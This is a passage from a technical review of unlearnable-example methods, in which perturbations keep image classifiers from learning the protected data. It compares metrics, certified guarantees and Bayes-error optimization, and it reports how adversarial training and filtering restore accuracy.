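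One would expect class-wise noise to disrupt training only on the task whose labels it follows. A pattern shared by all kitchen photographs helps a network name the scene but carries no information about how far away the table is, so the network must still use the photograph's content to estimate distance. In the EEG experiments with one pattern per person, the patterns likewise hid identity but hardly affected the other task.

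Li and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they applied BAIT noise computed for CIFAR-10 classification to segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. They reported results for only five classes. The usual score, which measures overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 80.9 to 40.0 for aeroplanes and from 84.4 to 60.4 for birds, but rose from 35.6 to 49.0 for bicycles.

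Ye and colleagues also propose replacing clean test accuracy with an "unlearnable distance", which counts the parts of a network whose parameters still strongly affect the training loss, relative to a network trained on clean data. A low value means that the network is learning little. On CIFAR-10, error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise gave similar accuracy, 26.52% and 29.85%, but their unlearnable distances were 0.187 and 1.639. The measure thus distinguishes learning little from learning the wrong thing.

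However, the distance is a poor guide to whether protection survives countermeasures. Adversarial training lowered it to 0.120 for error-minimizing noise, which would suggest better protection, but in tests by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training restored nearly all the accuracy.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

The evidence for every method above is experimental, so a new countermeasure can overturn it. Two lines of work seek provable guarantees instead. According to Wang and colleagues, *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2025), the source of the certified noise in the table above, derives an upper bound on the clean test accuracy a network can reach. It uses parametric smoothing, which examines how a classifier behaves under random changes to its parameters. A bound of this kind covers only networks whose parameters are close enough to those of the smoothed classifier, so it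 can't cover every network someone might train.

The CIFAR-100 results show how much that condition matters. With the certified noise, a ResNet-18 reached 2.62% accuracy on unfiltered images and 56.23% after a low-pass filter, which a trainer can apply in one line of code. The accuracy for clean filtered images was not much higher, at 63.20%. The certificate may still be correct, because a network trained on filtered images can end up with very different parameters.

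Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, start from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of data:

average over x of [ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ].

If 70% of the images that look like x are dogs and 30% are cats, the best guess is "dog", which is wrong 30% of the time. To estimate these probabilities, the method weights each image's neighbours by their similarity to it in the feature space of a trained network. An image near two dogs, with weights 0.9 and 0.6, and one cat, with weight 0.5, gets a 75% probability of being a dog and contributes 0.25 to the estimated error. The method then changes every image, within the usual cap of 8/255, to raise the average of these contributions.

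The theorem states that the estimated Bayes error will not fall if the similarity function is smooth and the steps are small enough. Even that seems to need a stronger proof, because the argument requires the gradient to change smoothly but establishes only that it is bounded. The maximum in the formula makes the gradient jump wherever two classes tie.

More importantly, the theorem puts no limit on clean test accuracy, because it concerns the altered data and the test uses unaltered data. In the earlier example, the class-coded mark lowers the Bayes error of the training data to zero, yet a network that relies on the mark does no better than chance on clean data.

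The estimated Bayes error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, which would still allow about 75% accuracy, but the trained network reached only 28.12%. Most of the damage must come from something other than the higher Bayes error, perhaps from features of the wrong classes, since the method tends to push examples towards other classes much as error-maximizing noise does. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to 74.5%.

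The method's most unusual result is that training with half of the images protected gave 69.68% accuracy, whereas training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%. In the earlier partial-coverage tests, adding protected images slightly raised accuracy, so noise that lowers it would be a considerable advance if others can reproduce the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested only sample-wise noise, and their objective couldn't lead to a universal adversarial perturbation if they measured similarity between the images themselves. Adding the same pattern to every image shifts the whole distribution without changing how much the classes overlap, so the Bayes error does not change. In the common-shift example, the shift still raised the error on clean data.
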